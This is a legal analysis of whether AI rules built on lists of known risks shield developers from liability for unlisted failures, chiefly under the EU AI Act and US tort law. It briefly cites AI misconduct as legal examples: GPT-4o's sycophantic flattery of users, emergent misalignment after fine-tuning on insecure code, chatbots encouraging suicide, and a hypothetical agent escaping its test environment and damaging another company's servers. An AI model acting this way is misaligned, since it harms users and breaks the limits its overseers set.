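# Whether AI rules built on lists of known risks shield developers from liability for unlisted failures

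## What a safe harbour is and what counts as an unlisted failure

A developer may pass every safety test that the law lists and then release an AI system that harms someone in a way no list covers. Someone must then decide who pays. This question arises because many AI rules define a developer's duties through a risk list, meaning a catalogue of risks, uses, tests or harms. These lists differ a good deal. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China with sixteen company policies and counted 314 risk categories. The government policies often lacked the more specific categories, such as the use of language models to promote self-harm, which company policies did name.

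A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from a penalty or a damages claim if that party met stated conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a common form, in which a company that finds its own violations through systematic audits, discloses them promptly and corrects them receives a lower penalty or immunity, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. This form needs no list of risks. When a safe harbour instead protects developers for working through a list, it is difficult to decide whether the protection covers an unlisted failure, which is a harmful failure that is not on any list in the applicable rule.

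### Penalties and damages

A regulator and a victim may each pursue the developer. The regulator acts for the public, enforces a particular statute, and can often fine a company for breaking it even if nobody was hurt. For practices that the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits, Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The victim sues for compensation, usually under general civil law that is much older than AI, and has to show a loss.

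Recital 9 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, leaves existing rights to compensation "unaffected and fully applicable". A provider can therefore satisfy the regulator and still lose in court. It can also be fined for missing documentation even if the omission injured no one.

A product can fall outside a regulator's definitions in one country while victims sue over similar products in another. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the narrow definitions in the UK's Online Safety Act. In California, the parents of a 16-year-old brought a wrongful-death claim against OpenAI in August 2025. Several families had also sued Google and Character.AI over teenagers' suicides, and the two companies agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement sets no precedent, and in 2025 the liability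 of US developers for what their assistants say was still largely unresolved.

Victims mostly rely on one of two kinds of claim. In **negligence**, the victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it, and caused harm as a result. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI developers, as experts, probably face a different standard of care from everyday users.

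Under **strict liability**, a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless, but what else they must prove varies. Product liability, which lawyers commonly call strict, still requires a defect in the product, while liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous for catastrophic harms, such as the death of a hundred or more people. A developer could not argue in its defence that the model acted unexpectedly.

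The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. In a civil case it normally lies on the victim, who must show that the claim is more likely true than not. This is difficult in AI cases. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that the systems are technically and legally opaque, which makes causes hard to trace after the event, and that the expertise needed to understand them makes suing more expensive. A rule that moves the burden can matter as much in practice as one that changes the standard of care.

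### What compliance can be worth

Suppose the developer did everything the list required. The effect of that on a damages claim can be anything from decisive to nil.

| Legal effect of compliance | How a court handles it | What remains for the victim of an unlisted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Dismisses the claim once the developer meets the statute's conditions | Nothing, unless the harm lies outside the shield's own terms |
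| Full defence | Hears the claim, then rejects it because the rule already settled the safety question in dispute | A claim, if the rule-maker never considered this risk |
| Rebuttable presumption | Assumes that the product was sound until the victim proves otherwise | A claim that is harder to prove |
| Evidence of due care | Weighs compliance along with all the other facts | A claim, with one piece of evidence against it |
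| No effect | Disregards compliance or keeps it from the jury | A claim, undiminished |

Immunity comes from a legislature. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would free the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a transparency report, and publish and follow a safety protocol that summarises the tests for reasonably foreseeable critical harms. As worded, the immunity is not limited to foreseeable harms, so it would also cover a critical harm that nobody foresaw.

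Tolomia (2026) reported in April, in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, that OpenAI backed the bill. The bill, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), has since stalled, and the Illinois Senate referred it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. A federal counterpart, the *Rise Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), has a "safe harbor" clause that offers AI developers conditional immunity from civil liability for errors.

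Courts can recognise a full defence without such a statute, but only under a demanding condition, which Geistfeld (2014) sets out in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*. A court has good reason to defer if an agency considered the full range of risks and feasible precautions for a product feature and then set the standard it judged best. On the traditional view, most product safety rules set only a minimum standard.

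Geistfeld shows why a minimum leaves room for liability with a small piece of algebra. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of a harm and L the size of the loss. Reasonable care requires the precaution when B < PL. Now suppose that a product carries two foreseeable risks, PL₁ and PL₂, and that the regulation deals only with the first. The regulator has then settled that

B₁ < PL₁

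and a court will accept as much. But the developer's duty covers both risks, so the court can still find that a more expensive precaution was due, because

B₂ < PL₁ + PL₂.

In a hypothetical case, a listed risk carries an expected loss of $1 million and the regulation requires a $500,000 test for it, while an unlisted but foreseeable risk carries an expected loss of $2 million. A $2 million safeguard that removes both risks would be worth its cost, so a developer that ran only the required test may have been negligent.

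A presumption is weaker than a defence because the victim can rebut it. A Utah statute, quoted in the 1999 case *Slisze v. Stanley-Bostitch*, creates a rebuttable presumption that a product is free from defect if its design or testing conformed to the government standards in force at the time. The court held that the statute did not stop a victim from suing in negligence alongside the defect claim.

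In most American courts, compliance is only some evidence of reasonable care. Geistfeld traces the rule to an 1892 Supreme Court decision about a railway that had taken the precautions a statute required at a crossing. The Court still left the question of negligence to the jury, reasoning that no legislature can fix in advance what prudence will require in every case. A few courts give compliance even less weight. *Evidence of Compliance* (Wittlin 2024) describes a late-2023 decision in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court broadly declared such evidence inadmissible in product liability cases. Part of the reasoning is that evidence of careful conduct has little bearing on a claim that does not depend on conduct.

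Most confusion about safe harbours comes from mistaking a weaker legal effect for a stronger one. A company announces that it met the recognised standard, and people conclude that nobody can sue it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that following a future standard from NIST, the US standards agency, would help a developer answer the charge that it acted recklessly. That may well be right, but recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and a developer that disproves it can still be found negligent. People can misread the EU's presumption of conformity in a similar way. It is a rebuttable assumption that a product meets the legal requirements that a standard covers, and it does not settle what a victim is owed.

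Legislators sometimes state explicitly that compliance is not a safe harbour. The U.S. Code provides that compliance with a federal motor vehicle safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". This rules out an automatic exemption, but on its face it does not stop a carmaker from offering its compliance as evidence.

### Three kinds of unlisted failure

The reason a list missed a failure matters a great deal to the legal outcome.

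Some unlisted failures are **known but omitted**. Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices, and the original list did not include systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added an entry for them and another for child sexual abuse material, citing the "widespread use" of such systems since the Act's adoption. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Parliament had voted for it on 16 June, so for more than five months a provider could argue that no entry in force covered its practice, even though the industry already knew of the harm.

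Others are **discoverable but not looked for**. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too much. OpenAI later explained that its offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users had generally looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts this admission with OpenAI's public promises of rigorous measurement. The case is close to being a known risk, since OpenAI was familiar with the hazard in general but had not measured it in this release.

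The last kind is a failure that was **undiscoverable at the time**, and convincing examples are hard to find. One candidate comes from Betley and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on computer code with security holes began to misbehave on tasks unrelated to coding. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls the observation surprising and its mechanism underexplored. If a firm had trained a coding assistant on flawed code two years earlier and the assistant had then given a customer dangerous medical advice, the firm could have said with some justice that no one had warned of such a failure. But Betley and colleagues found the effect by training a model and asking it unrelated questions, which a developer could have done sooner. The firm would have to persuade a court that the failure was undiscoverable, not just surprising.

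In Geistfeld's inequality, PL₂ stands for *foreseeable* harm, so a risk that the developer knew about but omitted, or that reasonable testing would have revealed, counts in full against a developer accused of negligence. An undiscoverable risk adds nothing to PL₂, so a developer is unlikely to be found negligent for it. Some product liability laws also expressly excuse such risks through the development-risk defence. Under a rule like the Future of Life Institute's, whether a risk was discoverable would hardly matter. A risk's classification can also change over time. Once researchers have published a finding, a developer who releases a system with the same fault can no longer say that nobody could have known.

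### Why legislators write lists, and what worries their critics

Despite these gaps, a legislator might keep a list rather than rely on a general duty of care. Developers want to know before release what the law requires, and the Digital Omnibus cites clarity about the scope of obligations as a reason for spelling out its new prohibition. A list may also limit compliance costs. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) records the European Commission's case for the AI Act as a light structure that would give companies legal certainty without raising costs disproportionately. According to the Omnibus, complying proved more burdensome than expected when the detailed standards meant to support the Act arrived late, which suggests that vague rules can raise costs too. Enforcement is also simpler with a list, because an inspector can check whether a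 company ran a named test, whereas a dispute over reasonable care may take a trial. Finally, a rule that applies before release can prevent an injury for which a court could only award compensation.

Kaminski grants much of this and sees good reasons for at least some risk regulation, her term for law that measures and reduces risks in advance while largely accepting the technology. But she argues that it handles known unknowns, the risks one can name without knowing whether they will occur, far better than unknown unknowns. With AI, she says, people can predict that systems will fail without being able to predict how. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more bluntly that even sophisticated risk taxonomies cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in real-world use. Kaminski also worries that easily counted harms crowd out those that are hard to count, such as injuries to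 dignity or autonomy.

She also objects that risk regulation typically doesn't compensate victims. Nor does it provide the feedback that lawsuits do, where a court examines a new kind of injury and regulators use the outcome when they revise their rules. Kretschmer and colleagues go further and would make liability the main instrument of AI regulation.

Kaminski limits her objection by noting that none of the AI laws and proposals she examined gave companies immunity from liability. While civil claims remain available, an incomplete list leaves a gap in prevention, but victims can still sue and regulators can still learn from the case. A safe harbour attached to the same list would prevent such cases for whatever it covered. The quality of the list and the strength of the legal protection therefore have to be judged together.

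A lawyer assessing an actual failure would first check the scope of the list, since a failure that looks unlisted may fall under a broad heading or a residual clause, which extends duties or powers to unnamed risks. The lawyer would then ask what compliance proves to the regulator. After that, the lawyer would turn to the civil questions of whether the failure makes the product defective, whether the developer can plead that nobody could have known about it, and whether following standards is a defence to a negligence claim. In the United States, the lawyer would finally check whether a statute expressly grants a safe harbour, because such a grant can override the answers to all the civil questions.

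## Checking whether a failure falls outside the EU AI Act's lists

The AI Act uses lists to assign most of its duties, but the lists name different kinds of thing. Suppose an AI system for sorting emergency calls starts sending whispered calls to the back of the queue. Annex III names the sorting of emergency calls as a high-risk use, so the system's provider (the company that markets it under its own name) has duties however the system fails, even though the Act never mentions whispering. The table follows the text as amended in July 2026, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) consolidates.

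| List | What it names | Closed? | Who can add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Prohibited practices | Yes | Parliament and Council, by legislation |
| Annex I | EU product laws whose products may contain high-risk AI | Yes | Parliament and Council, by legislation |
| Annex III | High-risk uses in eight areas | Yes | The Commission within those areas; Parliament and Council beyond them |
| Article 3(49) | Outcomes that make an event a "serious incident" | Closed for outcomes, open for causes | Parliament and Council, by legislation |

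### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and several other practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, with the two entries added in 2026 combined into one. Article 5 has no catch-all clause for unlisted practices that are equally harmful.

Some entries, however, are broad enough to cover failures their drafters didn't foresee. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where the objective *or the effect* is to distort that person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that deepens a lonely teenager's dependence on it might fall under this entry even if its developer didn't intend this, though a court would have to decide whether the chatbot "exploits"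 the teenager's age. The neighbouring entry on manipulation is harder to apply to accidents, because it covers only subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

### High-risk products and uses

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Section A of the annex covers toys, lifts and medical devices, among other products.

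An unexpected failure can affect this classification. Since July 2026, Article 6 has excluded components that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that decides on which floor an idle lift should wait may have been a safety component all along, even though it looks like a convenience feature, if a fault in it could move the lift while someone is stepping out.

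Hardly any of the Act applies directly to cars, trains, aircraft and the other products in Section B. Lawmakers instead have to write its requirements into the rules for each sector. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into this group, so a lawyer dealing with a factory robot would look mainly to machinery law.

Annex III lists uses of AI, regardless of the product, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains specific entries, some with exceptions. The entry for credit scoring, for example, excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A fraud detector would therefore fall outside that entry even if it wrongly locked thousands of people out of their accounts.

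The check depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If an employer uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant's provider can argue that it never offered the product for recruitment, but this argument fails if its own sales material suggests otherwise.

Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk rules if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk because, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment and register the system, and it cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people. If an authority later disagrees, it can require full compliance, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules faces a fine.

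### Serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Any malfunction that leads to one of these "directly or indirectly" counts, so a novel cause does not excuse a provider from reporting a death.

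The listed outcomes do not include near misses, meaning events that could have become serious incidents but did not. On a literal reading, they also exclude a two-day power cut that engineers fully reverse, unless it also produces one of the other listed results. It is doubtful that they include pure financial loss, which would have to count as harm to property.

A larger limit is that Article 73 requires only providers of *high-risk* systems to report these incidents. They normally have at most 15 days, or ten after a death. If a chatbot not on any high-risk list contributes to a suicide, the event may meet the definition without triggering this duty.

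### What remains when a system is on no list

Very little of the Act then applies. Providers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened. Article 50 requires disclosure that the user is dealing with a machine or with artificial content, but only for listed systems, and disclosure does not make a system safer. The Act only encourages providers to adopt the high-risk requirements.

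Separate rules cover large general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. These rules define systemic risk broadly enough to include reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety or society as a whole. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to mitigate such a risk when an evaluation raises serious concern about it, and can ask the provider to withdraw the model where necessary. The voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail.

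National authorities have weaker powers over ordinary unlisted systems. They can investigate any AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but they check whether it complies with the Act, and a system with few obligations may well comply. Article 82 lets them act against dangerous systems that do comply, but only those classified as high-risk.

Authorities must then rely on other law. Article 2(9) preserves EU consumer protection and product safety rules, and a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 as a "safety net" for products outside the high-risk requirements. This leaves a duty in place, but the recital is about AI related to products and may help less with harm from a purely online service.

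### How far Article 9 covers unlisted risks

For high-risk systems, however, Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life, and it does not list technical failures. The provider must identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system is used as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and any others found through monitoring after release.

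If published studies had already shown that speech software misreads whispering, the failure of the emergency-call system would be **known but omitted**. The provider would have had to analyse and address the risk even though the Act does not mention whispering.

Suppose no such study existed, but playing a few dozen whispered recordings would have revealed the problem. The failure is then **discoverable but not looked for**, and the argument depends on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable *misuse* but not reasonably foreseeable *risk*, so authorities and courts will have to settle how hard a provider must look. The regulator has a good argument here, because people hiding from an intruder whisper and an emergency line exists for people like them.

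The provider might argue that its system passed its tests. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and the provider may choose them where no standard sets them. A provider can therefore narrow an open-ended duty to a list of risks it chose itself. Passing tests based on that list should not be enough to show compliance, because the duty to identify foreseeable risks is separate from the duty to test.

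The failure might also have been **undiscoverable at the time**. For example, a phone maker might have changed its audio compression two years after the system's release, causing the system to mistake frightened voices for background noise. Article 9 did not require the provider to predict this. However, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, and Article 9(2)(c) requires it to evaluate other risks that the data reveals. The risk is known from then on, so a provider that ignored the first reports could be in breach even though it was blameless at release.

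Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use, while misuse appears in point (b). If hoax callers learned which phrases push a call to the front of the queue, a literal reading of point (d) would oblige the provider to study the hoaxes but not to do anything about them. However, Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2, including misuse. This broader reading is probably the better one, because it makes little sense to require providers to evaluate a risk but not to act on it.

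Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. If a city buys the system and then dismisses half of its call handlers, the provider could hardly prevent the longer waits through design. The exclusion is a weak defence for most technical faults, because providing information also counts as a way to reduce risk. A provider that knew about the whispering problem could at least have told dispatchers to send quiet calls to a person. The exclusion is more useful when the provider could not have discovered the risk and so could not have warned of it.

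### When the high-risk duties begin

None of these high-risk duties binds providers yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from **2 December 2027** for Annex III uses and from **2 August 2028** for Annex I products. The European Union says it delayed them because standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The first harmonised standard under the Act appeared in the Official Journal only on 14 October 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a product compliance consultancy.

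Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the delayed duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The recitals apply this exemption to a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A system could therefore fail in 2029 in a listed use, because of an obvious risk, without any breach of Article 9.

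### Research and testing before release

Some failures fall outside the Act because of the system's purpose or because of when they happen. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, even if the developer plans to sell it soon.

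Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent, and the agent breaks out of its test environment and damages another company's servers. Article 2(8) probably excludes this from the Act. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of the system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit that description well. The developer must still obey other EU law, and the servers' owner can sue under national law.

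The exclusion can end before any public release. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the Union for its intended purpose. A developer that uses an unreleased coding agent on its own software in Dublin has therefore probably put the agent into service, whereas the same use in California may not count. Even in Dublin, the agent might not be on any of the Act's lists.

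### How the lists grow, and how long it can take

The quickest way to extend a list is available only for Annex III. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission must consider whether the use has already caused harm or raised significant concern about likely harm, so it can act before anyone is harmed. It must also consider whether existing EU law offers effective redress, but Article 7 expressly excludes claims for damages from that assessment, so the possibility that victims could sue is no reason to keep a use off the list.

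Article 112 requires the Commission to review Annex III and the list of prohibited practices every year. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether Annex III needs new areas. It must assess the lists but doesn't have to change them, and adding a new area or prohibition requires a full legislative procedure.

The ban on non-consensual sexual imagery, which the original Act omitted, is the clearest example so far. EU legislators knew of the harm before they finished the AI Act. According to the ban's recitals, the same conduct may already be criminal under national laws within the scope of two directives, a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse and a directive of 14 May 2024 on violence against women. The Council and Parliament signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, a month after the second directive, and its original prohibitions began to apply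 on 2 February 2025.

Meanwhile, "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, were spreading. Legislators responded with a ban in the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in 2025 to simplify the Act. They cited no single incident. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026 and its final position on 16 June. The Council approved the law on 29 June, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

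The gap lasted 22 months from the day the original prohibitions applied, and almost 30 months from the signing of the Act. The harm was easy to describe and had few public defenders, and a suitable bill was already under way. A more contested addition could take longer.

The new entry also differs from most of the older ones because it contains an open-ended duty. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to produce such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them reliably. The provider of a general image generator must therefore consider kinds of misuse that no legislator has described. However, the ban on intimate imagery of adults covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people.

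During the gap, the omission was not a defence against a criminal prosecution or against a victim's claim under national rights to privacy and to their own image, which the recitals expressly preserve.

### Do the lists leave loopholes?

Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, argues that rules built on lists of known risks do shield developers from liability for unlisted failures, and blames lobbying by large technology companies and member states for much of the Act's weakness. She would have banned predictive policing outright and prohibited emotion recognition much more widely. She thinks Annex III omits important areas, including recommender systems, most of finance and insurance, scientific research, pricing algorithms and consumer chatbots. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not have prevented the chatbot harms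 she cites, which had already occurred and include encouragement to suicide, dieting tips for people with eating disorders, and false accusations of sexual assault.

She also objects to the self-assessment in Article 6(3). Earlier drafts treated every system built for a listed use as high-risk, but the final text lets a provider exempt its own product and sell it without waiting for approval. The public cannot read these assessments, and authorities may lack the staff to check many of them.

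The lists are only one part of the law. Article 9 also covers unlisted failures in high-risk systems, and authorities can overturn a self-assessment. Some omissions were deliberate. IBF Solutions explains that legislators left the recommender systems of very large social media platforms out of Annex III because the Digital Services Act already imposes risk management duties on those platforms. General product safety law, criminal law and civil claims cover some of the remaining failures.

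This reply is only partly successful. Article 9 does not cover Wachter's main examples, because it never applies to consumer chatbots outside Annex III. She also doubts that the open duties achieve much where they do apply. Her example is the Act's rule on training data, which requires providers to examine their data for bias but does not define bias or set an acceptable level. Wachter concedes that speech and tort law could cover some of these harms, but she notes that most of these rules apply only after the harm has occurred. The history of the imagery ban supports her on this.

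Wachter's proposal that the Commission make the missing additions to Annex III by delegated act is harder to carry out than she suggests. It might work for more kinds of insurance, which arguably belong under essential services. But Article 7 does not allow the Commission to create new areas, and consumer chatbots and recommender systems do not fit easily into any of the eight existing areas. Adding them would probably take the same legislative route as the imagery ban.

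Victims can still sue where the Act imposes no duty, but Wachter expects this to be hard. Discussing a proposed EU directive on AI liability, she observes that a claimant who has to prove fault must show that the defendant broke an obligation. For a system outside the high-risk list, the claimant would have to find that obligation in sectoral or national law.

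## Checking what a standard or the Code of Practice proves to a regulator

A provider covered by the AI Act will usually answer a regulator by showing that it followed a recognised document. For a high-risk system, this is a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For one of the most advanced general-purpose models, it is the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Both are voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance in other ways. But only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, which matters when neither document mentions the failure.

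### How a standard comes to carry a presumption

The presumption of conformity comes from Article 40 of the Act. Producing a standard that carries it takes years.

The process starts with a request from the European Commission, which first asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The Commission later prepared a second request to match the final text. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the work covers ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management.

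A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC then writes the drafts, and the public can comment before the national standards bodies vote. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, reached public enquiry on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation.

An adopted standard triggers Article 40 only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, so a provider that had applied the standard in August had no presumption of conformity until October.

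The last step is to work out how far the presumption extends. In the draft of its second request, the Commission repeats the limit in Article 40, that systems benefit only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The presumption therefore depends on whether the standard covers the legal requirement, not on whether it covers the failure, which can help or hurt a provider.

If a future risk-management standard told providers how to search for hazards without naming any, it could cover the whole duty to identify foreseeable risks. A provider that followed it would then be presumed to meet that duty for whispered emergency calls, even though the standard never mentions whispering. If the standard only prescribed tests for background noise and regional accents, it would cover the duty for those two hazards at most, and the provider would have no presumption of compliance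 for whispering.

Harmonised standards usually contain an Annex ZA, which matches their clauses to articles of the law. A lawyer should read that annex before accepting any statement that a system "meets the European standard".

### What the first cited standard reaches

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, written for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have such a system. The system must include written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, and must state who is responsible for what.

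EN 18286 covers how a company runs itself. If the provider of the emergency-call system conforms to it, an authority should accept that the provider has a procedure for finding risks, staff assigned to it, and records of what they did. Conformity does not show that the procedure found the whispering problem or that the speech recognition works. An authority investigating the misrouted calls would look at Article 9 on risk management and Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, and the provider would need a different standard or its own evidence for those articles.

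Even the presumption of conformity with Article 17 is uncertain. As adopted in 2024, Article 40 attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the Commission's draft request refers to Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in the next section of the Act. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft standard, Adam Leon Smith wrote that compliance would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17 once the Commission had cited the standard. The Commission presumably intended that result, since the purpose of citing a standard is to confer a presumption. A provider that relied on it in a serious dispute might still have to argue that the presumption covers Article 17.

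Smith also clears up a common confusion about whether a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023, counts as proof under Article 40 of the Act. It does not, though it may be useful evidence of good management. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, so it stayed outside the set of European standards.

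EN 18286 supports a duty that does not yet bind anyone. When the duty takes effect, providers of most Annex III systems will assess their own conformity without an outside body. A claim of conformity to EN 18286 will therefore often be the provider's own conclusion, and an authority can check whether it is true before giving the presumption of conformity any weight.

### How an authority can act despite the presumption

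Normally a provider must be able to show that its high-risk system complies. The presumption shifts this burden for the requirements that the standard covers, so the authority has to produce evidence of a breach. Recordings of misrouted calls might be enough, or an internal email showing that engineers knew about whispering and left it out of the risk file.

Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority that has reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the provider does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states, which can object.

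That notification must give the reason for the non-compliance, and Article 79 lists shortcomings in the harmonised standard as one possible reason. The legislators thus expected that a provider might follow a standard faithfully and still fail to comply with the law. If the Commission agrees that the standard is at fault, it starts a procedure under the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, which can end with the Commission withdrawing or restricting the citation. The presumption then ends or narrows for every provider using the standard.

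Article 82 applies when the authority has evaluated a high-risk system and found that it complies but is still dangerous. The authority must then require the provider to remove the risk, within a period that the authority can set.

This article matters most for failures that no one could have discovered at the time. If a phone maker's later change to its audio compression caused the misrouted calls, the provider may have met every requirement and followed every standard, and the authority may have no breach to punish. The authority can still order the provider to fix the system, so following a standard can protect a provider from a fine but doesn't entitle it to keep selling a dangerous product unchanged.

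For the other two kinds of unlisted failure, the authority would probably not need Article 82, because the provider would have only a weak argument that it had identified the foreseeable risks. The authority would need longer to prepare its case because of the presumption, but the case would probably not be much harder to win.

### Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice

Expert committees write harmonised standards, often with heavy participation from industry, but the Court of Justice can interpret those standards. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a case about stone that had caused cracks in a Dublin building, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. If a provider and an authority disagree about whether EN 18286 covers a particular duty, judges can therefore decide, whatever the committee intended.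 The ruling did not make standards compulsory.

*Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) makes it easier for outsiders to check what a standard covers. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which are copyrighted and sold by standards bodies. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of a product. A researcher who suspects that an AI standard omits a hazard can use the same reasoning to request the text.

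### The Code of Practice and its two routes to a risk

Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. No harmonised standard yet covers general-purpose models, so until one does, these providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 56, the AI Office helps draw up such codes, and the Commission and member states assess them. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

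The Code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity for following harmonised standards, but not for following codes. A signatory that has done everything in the Code therefore has a good argument that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still reject that argument.

The relevant part of the Code of Practice is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must identify systemic risks in two ways.

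One route is a short list. Appendix 1.4 names four specified systemic risks, and every signatory must assess all of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

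The other route is open-ended. The signatory compiles its own list of risks its model could pose, using five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, economic security, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. It must also consider what it has learned from incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific advisers. It then analyses each risk on the list and decides which are systemic risks of this model.

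| Stage | The four specified risks | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to assess it | The Code decides | The signatory decides after the open process |
| Judging whether it is acceptable | Measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities | The same tiers, or other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk |
| Analysis and mitigation | Full process | Full process once the signatory has identified it |

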